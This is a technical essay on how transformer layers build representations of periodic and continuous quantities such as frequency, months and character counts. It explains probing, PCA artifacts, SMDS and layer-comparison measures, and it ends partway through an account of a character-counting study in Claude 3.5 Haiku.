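# How transformers build up representations of periodic and continuous quantities across layers

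## What it means for a feature to be absent at the input

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as a sentence, a sound recording or a series of measurements, and computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each position. Most current language models are transformers. Researchers have found that the activations often form a recognisable shape. When a quantity in the input rises steadily, the activations may move along a curve, and when the quantity returns to its starting value, as the date does every year, the curve may close into a ring.

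The word "March" names a month, so a model can store a suitable vector for it. But no single sample of a sound contains the frequency of a tone, and no single word contains the number of characters so far in a line, yet a curve representing such a quantity can appear in later layers. "Not in the input" can describe three different situations, and the layers of a transformer can remedy only two of them.

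### What a layer does

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. A token may be a piece of text, a quantised sample (one sample of a signal, rounded to one of a fixed set of levels), or a patch of several consecutive samples. The model first gives each token a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). For each position, an attention head computes weights over the positions it can attend to and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, for instance by setting the negative ones to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

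Neither component overwrites what was there before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer as a running sum, which they call the residual stream: there is one vector at each token position, and every layer adds its output to it. If h(l) stands for the residual stream after l layers, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

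The order of the two additions matters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write them out separately. The attention heads compute their output from h(l), while the MLP computes its output from h(l) with the attention output already added. A single layer can therefore bring something in from another position and then apply a nonlinear function to it. (Both works leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each component, on the grounds that neighbouring weights can absorb most of it.)

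Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an output step. This model cannot move information between positions, so at best it can predict the next token from the current one. Adding MLPs would not change that, since an MLP works on one position at a time. Only attention can move information about one token to the position of another.

### Factors and their curves

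A factor is a property of the input that an experimenter can vary, such as frequency, pitch or character count. A factor is periodic if its values cycle back to the start, as angles, months and notes within an octave do. Frequency here means the rate at which a signal oscillates, not how often a word occurs in a text. It is not a periodic factor, even though the signals it describes are periodic, because it does not return to its starting value as it increases.

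Most papers use the word "feature" instead of "factor", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure inside the model. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses it for the set of values a concept can take, together with a distance between those values, which is close to what "factor" means here.

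Their hypothesis is that each value of the factor corresponds to its own direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, which is a mild assumption, the directions must form a copy of that set, which may be bent or stretched but not torn or glued together. An interval of values yields a curve, a circle yields a loop, and seven separate values yield seven separate points. This copy is the representation manifold, the curve or surface that activations trace as a factor varies.

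Modell and colleagues checked this on, among other things, the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder (a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions) to isolate the part of each activation concerned with years, then ranked the results by distance along the curve. This ranking matched calendar order with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. The curve was far from straight, and they suggest its shape depends on what later layers need. If those layers only need to read off the value z with a weighted sum, an arc is enough. If they also need z², z³ and so on up to the power p, the curve has to wind through p + 2 dimensions, even though z has only one degree of freedom.

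Researchers usually have activations for only some values and interpolate the rest, so it is unclear how much of such a curve exists in the model. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested the interpolated stretches between days of the week and found evidence for seven discrete states rather than a continuous ring. Perhaps we should expect this, since there are no values between Monday and Tuesday. Frequency is a better candidate for a continuous curve, because its intermediate values occur in the input.

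### Three ways to be absent

Suppose that someone tries to recover a factor from a single embedding, before the first layer, and fails. The failure has three possible explanations.

The whole input may not determine the factor. For example, a recording of a voice does not determine the colour of the speaker's shirt, and adding layers cannot supply the missing information. Each layer computes its output from the output of the previous layer, so the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, applies: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took this as the starting point for their study of image classifiers. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proves a layer-by-layer version for deterministic models. Its theorem concerns "binding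 information" (roughly, which properties go with which object), but the argument needs only that each layer is a function of the previous one. A trained model may still guess the shirt's colour rather well if most shirts in its training data were white, but the guess would then rely on knowledge about shirts in general and not on the recording.

In the second case, the whole input determines the factor, but no single token does. The character count of a line is an example, since it is a sum over many tokens. A layer can add this count at a position that lacked it without violating the data processing inequality, which applies to the residual stream at all positions taken together. Through attention, the vector at one position depends on the previous layer's vectors at other positions as well as its own. The information at one position can therefore grow with depth, up to what all the tokens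 within reach of attention jointly provide. In a language model that works from left to right, those are the current token and the ones before it.

Some factors are fully determined by the token and present in its vector, but not linearly decodable from it. A factor is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the activations predicts it. For a periodic factor, the weighted sums must predict its sine and cosine, because a weighted sum for the angle itself would have to jump where the cycle restarts.

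Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's sense the cipher text has as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation would turn one into the other, yet a reader with ordinary means can do nothing with it. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of permitted predictors:

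I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest expected log loss (a standard penalty for bad predictions) that any predictor in V can reach without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. If V contains every possible function, the difference is mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the difference is proportional to the R² of linear regression, and the inequality can fail. Like decryption, a layer can create information that is usable in this sense.

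Alain and Bengio saw the effect even in a small image network with random weights. They trained linear classifiers, which they called probes, to recognise handwritten digits from the network's successive stages. (The word "probe" now covers any small model trained to predict a factor from activations.) The error fell from 8% to 2% across these stages, and the largest improvement came at the first nonlinear step. Random layers cannot have added anything about the digits, so they only rearranged what the pixels already held.

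### One sample per token

A sine wave is the simplest signal in which all three kinds of absence occur. Let

x(t) = sin(wt + p)

where t counts samples, w is the frequency in radians per sample, and p is the phase, the point in the cycle at which the wave starts. Let each token be one sample. With w = 0.5 and p = 0, the sample at t = 2 is sin(1), or 0.841. But w = 1 with p = −1 gives the same value there, and so does any other w with p = 1 − 2w. One sample does not fix the frequency, and an MLP that works on that position alone cannot recover it, however large it is.

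Two samples nearly determine the frequency if we know that the wave has amplitude 1. The values 0.479 at t = 1 and 0.841 at t = 2 fit w = 0.5 and only one other frequency below π, about 1.642, with a different phase. A third sample at t = 3 distinguishes them, because the slower wave rises to 0.997 and the faster one drops to −0.598.

With three samples there is also a formula, and it works for a wave of any height. Dawg (2017), in *Exact Near Instantaneous Frequency Formulas Best at Peaks (Part 1)*, derives it by expanding the two neighbours of a sample:

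x(t+1) = sin(wt + p) cos w + cos(wt + p) sin w

x(t−1) = sin(wt + p) cos w − cos(wt + p) sin w

The second terms cancel in the sum, which leaves x(t−1) + x(t+1) = 2x(t) cos w. Hence, when x(t) is not zero,

cos w = (x(t−1) + x(t+1)) / (2x(t))

For the samples 0.479, 0.841 and 0.997, the right-hand side is 0.878, which is the cosine of 0.5 radians. When x(t) is zero, its two neighbours also sum to zero and the formula gives 0/0, so we move along one sample to avoid this.

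The calculation has to gather the three samples at one position and combine them nonlinearly, and in principle one transformer layer can do both. If the embeddings hold the sample value along some direction, an attention head that puts half its weight on each neighbour will write their mean into the residual stream at position t. The cosine of w is that mean divided by x(t), and an MLP can approximate the division as long as x(t) stays away from zero. In a left-to-right model, position t cannot attend to x(t+1), so the calculation has to run one step late, with x(t−1) as the middle sample. This argument shows that the architecture allows the calculation, but not that a trained model does it this way.

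Recovering the frequency w from the samples requires a nonlinear step. Shifting a wave's phase by half a turn changes the sign of every sample, and so of any weighted sum of the samples, but not the frequency. Even with a constant added, a weighted sum can give both waves the same answer only if it outputs that constant for every wave, in which case it can't distinguish frequencies. This holds for any number of samples. If all phases are equally likely, a linear regression of cos w on the raw samples has an R² of exactly zero, although the samples determine w.

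The three-sample formula is exact, but small errors in the samples can make its estimate very inaccurate. Lyons (2017), in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation Based on Time-Domain Samples*, credits the formula to Clay Turner and reports testing it on a 700 Hz tone sampled 8,000 times a second. It performed very badly even when the noise had only a millionth of the signal's power. Rounding causes similar problems. To one decimal place, the three samples above become 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and the formula then returns a frequency of about 0.36 instead of 0.5. Quantised tokens have this kind of error, though it is usually smaller, so a model that needed a reliable frequency would do better to use more than three samples. According to Adelson (1997), in *Frequency estimation from few measurements*, a stretch shorter than one cycle can give a good estimate under noise with some additional samples, though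 not very many.

Aliasing sets a firmer limit. The cosine takes the same value at w, 2π − w and 2π + w, and these frequencies can produce identical samples. At 8,000 samples a second, a tone of 8,700 Hz produces exactly the same samples as a 700 Hz tone, and so does a tone of 7,300 Hz with a suitable phase. The answer is unique only for frequencies below half the sampling rate, the Nyquist frequency, which corresponds to w = π. Without that restriction, even the whole input doesn't determine the frequency, and a model can only favour the candidate that was more common in its training data.

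### Three samples per token

If the same wave is cut into patches of three, one token consists of the values 0.479, 0.841 and 0.997. This token determines w by itself (again for frequencies below π), so attention doesn't need to gather samples from other positions. Whether the frequency is linearly decodable depends on how the model turns the patch into an embedding. If it multiplies the patch by a matrix, the argument about the change of sign still applies, since every weighted sum of the embedding is a weighted sum of the samples. The frequency is then not linearly decodable from the embedding, but the MLP in the first layer could make it so without information from any other position. If the model uses a small nonlinear network to make its embeddings, that network can do the division, and the frequency may be linearly decodable before the first layer. This may also be true if the model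 has a finite list of possible patches and stores a vector for each, since training can arrange those vectors in any way, including in order of frequency.

So a wave's frequency can be absent from the input at a given position in one model and present in another, depending on what the designer chose as a token. A claim that frequency is "absent at the input" therefore needs a description of the tokens.

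Absence at the input is also partly a matter of degree. At 8,000 samples per second, a patch of 16 samples lasts 2 milliseconds. A 700 Hz tone completes 1.4 cycles in that time, and a 50 Hz hum completes a tenth of a cycle. Without noise, either patch would be enough to determine the frequency. With noise, however, Lyons found that the three-sample formula becomes wildly inaccurate when the frequency is below about a twentieth of the sampling rate. A 16-sample patch allows better methods, but a tenth of a cycle still provides little information about the frequency. Presumably, some models have high frequencies available at each position from the start and can determine low ones only through attention, but this needs to be measured in real audio and time-series models.

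When the input does determine a factor, we still have to explain why its activations lie on a curve. Researchers have offered three explanations. The first is that the layers build the curve by combining pieces from several positions. A plausible example is the character count, which *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) places on a curve in a six-dimensional subspace. The second is that the shape comes from the data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) builds on results in which curved representations reflect symmetries in the data's statistics. The third is that the layers gradually refine a shared estimate. Alain and Bengio raised this possibility for image networks when they asked whether successive layers improve one representation or replace it with a different one.

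## How a manifold is followed from layer to layer

The three explanations lead to different predictions at each depth. If the layers build the curve from pieces, it should be missing at first and appear at some later layer. If the shape comes from the data, it may already be visible in the embeddings. If the layers refine an estimate, a rough curve should become cleaner while staying in much the same place. To test these predictions, a researcher needs to measure the curve at every layer and have a rule for deciding when two layers hold the same curve.

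### From inputs to a centroid curve

The researcher starts by varying one factor and holding the rest fixed. Suppose the factor is the frequency w of the sine wave sin(wt + p), with one sample per token. All the waves can easily have the same amplitude and length, but the phase p needs more care. If p is always zero, the sample at t = 2 is sin(2w), which rises steadily until w reaches π/4. In that range, a single sample determines the frequency, which it could not do if the phase varied. A probe would then find the frequency in the embedding, but only because of how the researcher chose the inputs. A better design repeats the sweep through the frequencies at many phases, holding the phase fixed during each sweep.

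In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent dates, durations and times of day. Each prompt describes three people, each doing something at a different time, and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The first person that took a bus was". They kept this frame fixed and drew the names, actions and times at random.

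The next step is to run the model on every input and record the residual stream at the embedding (layer 0) and after each layer. Without layer 0, nobody can tell whether the layers added anything. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, keep layer 0 for this reason, but for most prompts they average the activations over all token positions. That suits their questions about whole prompts but would spoil a study of character counts. The count is a sum of token lengths, so if the embeddings hold each token's length along some direction and every line has the same number of tokens, the average embedding already gives the count, even though no single position has it. The researcher should therefore record one position, such as the last token of the phrase that mentions the factor.

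Let h_l(x) be the activation at that position after layer l for input x. The centroid for a factor value z is the mean over the n inputs that share this value:

m_l(z) = (1/n) Σ h_l(x)

Joining the centroids in the order of z gives the centroid curve. It lies in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers usually view it using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the centroids vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. A perfect ring needs two components, with equal variance.

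A Fourier transform over the factor values shows how the curve repeats. For a periodic factor with K equally spaced values, numbered k = 0 to K − 1, it is

c_l(j) = (1/K) Σ m_l(k) e^(−2πijk/K)

where j is the number of the harmonic and the sum runs over k. The squared lengths of c_l(j) and c_l(K − j) together give the variance of the centroid curve in harmonic j. If the centroids lie on a ring, m(k) = a cos(2πk/K) + b sin(2πk/K) for some vectors a and b, and all the variance is in harmonic 1. The reverse does not hold. If b is zero, the centroids move back and forth along a straight line, and the variance is still all in harmonic 1. A circle also requires that a and b have equal length and be at right angles, which can be checked because c(1) = (a − ib)/2.

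For a factor that is not periodic, such as character count, the Fourier transform treats the last value as a neighbour of the first. The jump between them adds variance to the high harmonics that does not come from the model. A cosine transform avoids the jump.

### Probes and fitted curves

Researchers usually fit a linear probe to the individual activations from some of the inputs and score it on the others by

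R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than this has a negative score. For a periodic factor, y is the sine or the cosine of the angle.

A linear probe for the value itself can reach a high R² even when the activations lie on a curved path. Suppose they lie on a semicircle, at the points (cos z, sin z), with z spread evenly from −π/2 to π/2. The best linear probe for z multiplies the sine by 4/π, and its R² is 96/π⁴, or 0.986. Even on a complete ring, with z spread evenly from −π to π, the best linear probe has an R² of 6/π², or 0.61, despite the jump in z where the cycle restarts. If the curve also contains harmonics 2 to 5, the R² rises to 0.89.

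These numbers come from the Fourier series of a straight line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows more generally that when representations consist of Fourier modes, the best linear decoder computes the series using only the available modes, and its error is the missing high-frequency terms. The paper applies this to earlier findings in which linear decoders recovered years, latitudes and longitudes from language models. Those decoders can work well even though the underlying curve or surface bends through many dimensions.

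To find out whether the curve is a line or a ring, the researcher can fit both to the centroids:

m(z) ≈ c + A g(z)

Here g(z) is z for a line, (cos z, sin z) for a ring, and (z, cos z, sin z) for a helix, and the vector c and the matrix A come from a least-squares fit. A helix fits at least as well as a line because it contains the line as a special case, so the comparison is fair only if the researcher fits each curve to some of the factor values and measures its error on the others. Even then, a narrow range of values may not distinguish a ring from a line, because a short arc of a large circle is nearly straight.

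### Comparing candidate shapes

Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling (SMDS), the method that Tiblias and colleagues introduced, compares distances instead of coordinates. For each candidate shape, the researcher writes down how far apart any two factor values should be. SMDS then looks for a linear map W, from the activations to a few dimensions, that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. It minimises

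L = Σ (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖² − d(y_i, y_j)²)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs, x_i is an activation, y_i its factor value, and d the distance that the candidate shape prescribes.

The values are scaled from 0 to 1. For a ring, the distance between two values that differ by δ is 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), which is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. Two dates half a year apart get a distance of 2, the full diameter, while 1 January and 31 December get a distance of 0. For a line, the distance is δ, and for separate clusters it is 0 within a cluster and 1 between different clusters. The other four candidates are a semicircle, a ring measured in discrete steps, and versions of the line and the semicircle on a logarithmic scale.

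The score is the stress on inputs that the researcher kept out of the fit:

S = Σ (‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

Lower stress (S) means a better fit. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher values are better. They fitted all seven shapes at every layer of five instruction-tuned language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and at every layer of three untuned versions.

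A ring was the best fit for calendar dates in nearly all of these models. Durations, and intervals such as "every three weeks", fitted a logarithmic line, on which the step from a day to a week is about as long as the step from a month to a year. But the dataset's labels were also spaced logarithmically, and the paper leaves open whether the compression comes from the models or the data. The shape also depended on the question. When a prompt about dates ended by asking who was born in spring, the activations at its end formed clusters instead of a ring.

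The margins between shapes were often small. For the locations of cities in one Llama model, a sphere scored 2.285 and the next best shape 2.118. Tiblias and colleagues had to repeat the cross-validation and add 500 rounds of resampling before one shape stood out for each task. They suggest that models may hold several valid representations of the same factor. A simpler possibility is that a single curve fits more than one shape. The map W can ignore some directions and stretch others, so a good score for a ring means that some projection of the activations is a ring, and the full curve may be much more complicated. A curve with several harmonics contains a ring and, as the R² of 0.89 above shows, something close to a line, so it could score well on both.

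SMDS can also be used to follow a shape through the model. In the early layers, Tiblias and colleagues found the clearest structure at the last token of the date or time. In later layers, similar structure appeared at the end of the prompt and then at the answer, with noticeably higher stress. This fits with attention copying the information forward, and they suggest that the copy is noisier because later tokens have gathered more context.

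The structure was clearest at different layers in different models. In a test with two factors at once, an event's duration and start date, the best layer was 20 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but 2 in Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. Scores at these layers were between 2.17 and 2.60. They dropped to about 0.5 with randomly assigned labels, so the method had not simply forced the activations into the desired shape.

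Tiblias and colleagues added noise to these directions at the first layer to test whether the models' accuracy depended on them. Accuracy fell even when the noise covered only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Adding noise to the same directions at later layers lowered accuracy less, perhaps because other positions had already received the information.

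### Learning the shape from the activations

SMDS can only rank the shapes that the researcher thought of. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, describes a method without such a list, the Manifold Probe. An ordinary probe starts with a fixed target, such as the year, and looks for the weighted sum that predicts it. The Manifold Probe also chooses the target. It looks for a function f of the factor value z, together with weights w and a constant b, that minimise

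Σ (f(z_i) − w·x_i − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The last term penalises functions that bend sharply, and the middle one penalises large weights. Without further conditions, f = 0 and w = 0 would be a perfect and useless solution, so f must have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Once the method has found the best function f₁, it searches for the next best, f₂, which must be uncorrelated with f₁, and so on. A regression of the activations on each function then gives the direction u_k in which the model stores it. The estimated curve is

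φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

For a clean ring, the method would return the sine and the cosine, or some rotation of them, without anyone having proposed a ring.

Modell applied this to Llama 2-7b, an open-weight language model with 32 layers, using two datasets. One had the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other had the names of 17,381 places in the United States. For the titles, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself. The probe also found other functions, and after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, five roughly picked out individual decades. Their R² on new titles was between 0.34 and 0.44, so an individual title's position on the curve was quite uncertain. For the places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions corresponded to single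 states.

In both datasets, the functions became more predictable through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Modell also tested whether the model uses the curve, by adding φ(z) for a chosen year to the activation at the last token of a title and recording which release year the model gave. This shifted the answers towards the chosen year most strongly at layer 8 or 14, depending on the title's decade. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20, although the year was still about as easy to decode there. A probe's score at a layer therefore does not show whether later layers still read the curve from that position.

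The method assumes that the factor is independent of everything else in the input. Release dates may not meet this assumption, since musical styles and the wording of titles change over time, so the estimated curve for years may partly reflect style. Modell also expects that large models may require tens of thousands of examples, or a preliminary PCA to reduce the number of dimensions.

### When the ring turns

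A natural way to compare layers is to train a probe at one layer and apply it at the next. The probe can fail badly there even when no information has been lost. Suppose the twelve months lie on a ring at layer 4, so that a month with angle θ has the activation (cos θ, sin θ) in two directions of the residual stream. The cosine probe returns the first coordinate and the sine probe returns the second, both with an R² of 1.

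Now suppose layer 5 turns the ring by 90 degrees. The activation becomes (−sin θ, cos θ). The old probe for the cosine still returns the first coordinate, which is now −sin θ. Its mean squared error is the mean of (cos θ + sin θ)², which is 1, while the variance of cos θ is 0.5. Hence

R² = 1 − 1/0.5 = −1

The same happens with the sine. The old probes decode January as April and April as July, always three months too late. New probes trained at layer 5 score 1 again, because the cosine is now the second coordinate and the sine is minus the first. The distance between any two months is unchanged.

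When the ring has turned by an angle a, the old probes score 2 cos a − 1. If each layer turns it by 10 degrees, the score is 0.97 after one layer and 0 after six. Someone who looked only at the old probes might conclude that the representation of the months had gradually disappeared, even though the ring was intact throughout.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so to turn a ring in place, a layer has to write a vector that cancels the old position and supplies the new one. If the two positions are at right angles, this vector is √2 times as long as the ring's radius. It may be easier for the layer to write a copy of the ring in two new directions. Probes fitted to the original ring still score 1 if the original remains, and score 0 if another component erases it.

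Many figures plot each layer using a PCA fitted to that layer alone, which can make a ring appear to rotate or flip from one panel to the next when the activations have hardly changed. The sign of each principal component is arbitrary, and the angle at which PCA draws a ring is also arbitrary because the ring's two components have equal variance.

Pandey and colleagues avoid this by fitting one PCA to the embeddings and applying it unchanged to every later layer. They use it only for plots and compute all their numbers in the full space. But axes from layer 0 could be the wrong choice for a factor that is absent at the input. These axes capture the directions in which the embeddings vary, so if a later layer writes the new curve in other directions, the plot won't show it. It is safer to fit one PCA to the centroids of all layers together, after scaling each layer to the same total variance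 so that the layers with the largest activations do not dominate.

### Measures that compare layers

Several measures are invariant to rotation. Let A and B be the matrices of centroids at two layers, with one row per factor value and the mean subtracted.

To compute a distance-matrix correlation, the researcher calculates the distances between all pairs of rows in A, does the same for B, and correlates the two lists. The method comes from neuroscience, where it is called representational similarity analysis. Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling a layer's centroids does not change the result.

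Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection R that brings B as close as possible to A, and measures the remaining error as ‖A − BR‖². If the singular value decomposition of BᵀA is UΣVᵀ, then the best R is UVᵀ. Researchers usually scale A and B to the same size first. The alignment also shows which centroids are out of place, which a correlation does not.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives one number between 0 and 1:

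CKA = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

Each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is often applied to all of a layer's activations instead of the centroids, and then it can miss a small manifold entirely. Suppose 99% of the variance at layer 4 lies along one direction unrelated to the months, and the ring of months accounts for the other 1%. If layer 5 removes the ring and changes nothing else, the CKA between the two layers is above 0.9999. CKA on the centroids would make the loss obvious, because the other properties are averaged out.

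Principal angles compare the planes, or larger subspaces, in which two curves lie. If the columns of P and Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of PᵀQ are the cosines of the principal angles. This comparison makes sense between layers of one model because they all write to the same residual stream, but it would mean little between different models, which have no coordinates in common.

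The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the manifold. It is 1 for a ring, even though a ring spans two dimensions. A common way to estimate it is to divide each activation's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. On a d-dimensional manifold, the logarithm of this ratio averages 1/d, so the estimate is the reciprocal of that average. This method fails on evenly spaced centroids, because the two nearest neighbours are equally far away, which makes the logarithm zero and the estimated dimension infinite. It needs individual activations instead, and noise in these will raise the estimate.

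The table shows the measures for a ring of twelve months that changes in three different ways between two layers. For the Procrustes error, both sets of centroids have a total squared length of 1.

| Measure | Turned by 90° in its plane | Moved to a perpendicular plane | Squashed to half its width |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of old probes (cosine, sine) | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.75 |
| R² of new probes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
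| Distance-matrix correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Procrustes error | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Principal angles | 0°, 0° | 90°, 90° | 0°, 0° |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |

New probes score 1 in every column, so on their own they show only that the information is still there. Locating it requires the old probes or the principal angles, and checking whether the shape has changed requires the distances. None of the measures shows which component made the change.

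### Waves in any smooth data

PCA can produce curves and rings from data with very little structure. The clearest example is a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied such walks because people had been using PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training. They proved that for a long walk of n steps, in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position along component k at step t is proportional to

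cos(πkt/n)

and that component k has a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. This is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

Every component of the random walk is a wave, although nothing in the walk oscillates. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. We would therefore see a U-shaped curve of years in such a plot if each year's centroid differed from the previous one by a random step.

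The principal components of a closed walk, which ends where it began, are sines and cosines in pairs of equal variance, so the first two trace a ring. For a periodic factor such as the month, similar activations for neighbouring months are therefore enough to produce a ring in the PCA plot. The ring shows that the activations follow the order of the months and return to the start, but it isn't evidence that the model has set aside two dimensions for a circle.

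Neuroscientists have met the same problem in recordings of brain activity. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that PCA produces oscillating components when the signals are smooth in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording's commentary on this work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), compares PCA to a low-pass filter. Many different signals share the same slow part, so very different datasets can yield similar components.

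*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the case of shifted signals with a short calculation. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump z(t), but neuron i has a small delay of its own, so that its response is a_i z(t + τ_i). For small delays this is approximately

a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bump. Without the delays, one component would describe all the neurons. With them, PCA finds another component that follows the slope, and the higher terms of the expansion add more. Something similar could happen in a transformer if different directions of the residual stream responded to character count with the same bump, each centred on a slightly different count. In that case the extra components would at least reflect a real difference between the directions.

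Shuffling the factor labels is too weak a control for this, because it removes the smoothness along with everything else, so a random walk would also pass the test. A better comparison is with random curves whose neighbouring points are as similar as those in the model. The harmonics also help, because a true circle has all its centroid variance in harmonic 1, while a closed random walk has 61% there and 15% in harmonic 2. A smoother random curve would be closer to the circle, so the random curves need to be as smooth as the model's.

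Another remedy is evidence that does not depend on PCA. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA to plot how a transformer's behaviour changes over training, and warns that this effect can produce turning points in such plots. The paper treats the trend in its own plot as meaningful only because the model's loss on unfamiliar inputs follows the same trend.

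Waves in the components can also arise from how often words occur together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* makes this prediction and confirms it in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The waves are real, but a random walk has them too, so their presence alone is not enough to tell whether this explanation or another is correct.

### Averages and baselines

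A centroid curve can look much cleaner than the activations it averages. Suppose the months lie on a ring of radius 1, and each activation has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 in both directions. Averaging 400 inputs per month reduces the noise to 0.1, so the twelve centroids form a neat ring. But the sine and cosine each have a variance of only 0.5, while the noise has a variance of 4, so the best linear probe in that plane has an R² of 0.5/4.5, or 0.11. A later layer could recover very little about the month from one such activation.

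Averaging can also produce a curve that no activation follows. If every activation is at one of two points, and the proportion at the second point grows steadily with the factor, the centroids move along a straight line between the points, even though no activations lie there. Plotting individual activations around the centroids and scoring probes on single held-out inputs addresses both problems.

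A score can rise with depth even without training, as in Alain and Bengio's random network, where linear probes became more accurate from stage to stage. To show that training produced a manifold, a researcher therefore needs the same measurements on a copy of the model with random weights. Pandey and colleagues include this control in their study of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. They follow each prompt's activation through the layers, rather than a curve over factor values at one layer, and report that prompts with related meanings come closer together in the middle and later layers. According to their abstract, this does not happen with random weights. They also shuffle the order of the layers, but this is a weaker test because shuffling the points of almost any smooth path would change its length and curvature.

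Testing an untrained network does not remove the need for the embedding baseline, because only a probe on layer 0 of the trained model can reveal whether the learned embeddings already contain the curve. If they do, the trained model may succeed where the random copy fails even though its layers contributed nothing. If the layer 0 probe fails at a single position, a second probe on the embeddings of all positions within reach shows whether a weighted sum over positions would have been enough. If the second probe succeeds, attention could have produced the result by gathering and adding embeddings. If it fails even though the whole input determines the factor, some nonlinear step must have taken place.

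## The view that layers build the representation from parts

On the view that layers build the representation from parts, each component of the model adds something simple, and the curve exists only in the sum of these contributions. The most detailed evidence comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, in which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line.

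### The task and the input

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that trains on them has to predict line breaks. The prediction depends on how wide the earlier lines were, how many characters the current line has, and whether the next word fits. A person can see this on the page, but a language model receives only a sequence of integers, one for each token.

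Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to all of them, and by the third line it predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. In one prompt with a limit of 50, the last line has reached 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and this word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a newline token. In a matching prompt the next word is "tin", which fits.

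Token embeddings already encode each token's length. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same length, from 1 to 14 characters. The averages formed a ring in the first two principal components and oscillated along the third, and these three components explained 70% of the variance in the averages. But a token such as "called" has the same embedding wherever it appears in a line, so the embedding cannot contain the running count of characters.

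### From token lengths to a count

To show how attention could turn lengths into a count, Gurnee and colleagues describe an idealised head. The weights of a head always sum to 1, so a head that has nothing to collect must still attend to something. This one attends to the last newline, for which its output is zero. (Researchers call such a resting place an attention sink.) Each later token takes a fixed share α of the attention away from the newline, and contributes a vector in a fixed direction v whose length is the token's number of characters. After j tokens with lengths n₁ to n_j, the head writes

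α(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_j) v

The head's output is the character count times a constant α, so it moves along a ray as the line grows. If α is 0.02, a count of 42 gives an output of 0.84, and the head has no attention left to assign after 50 tokens.

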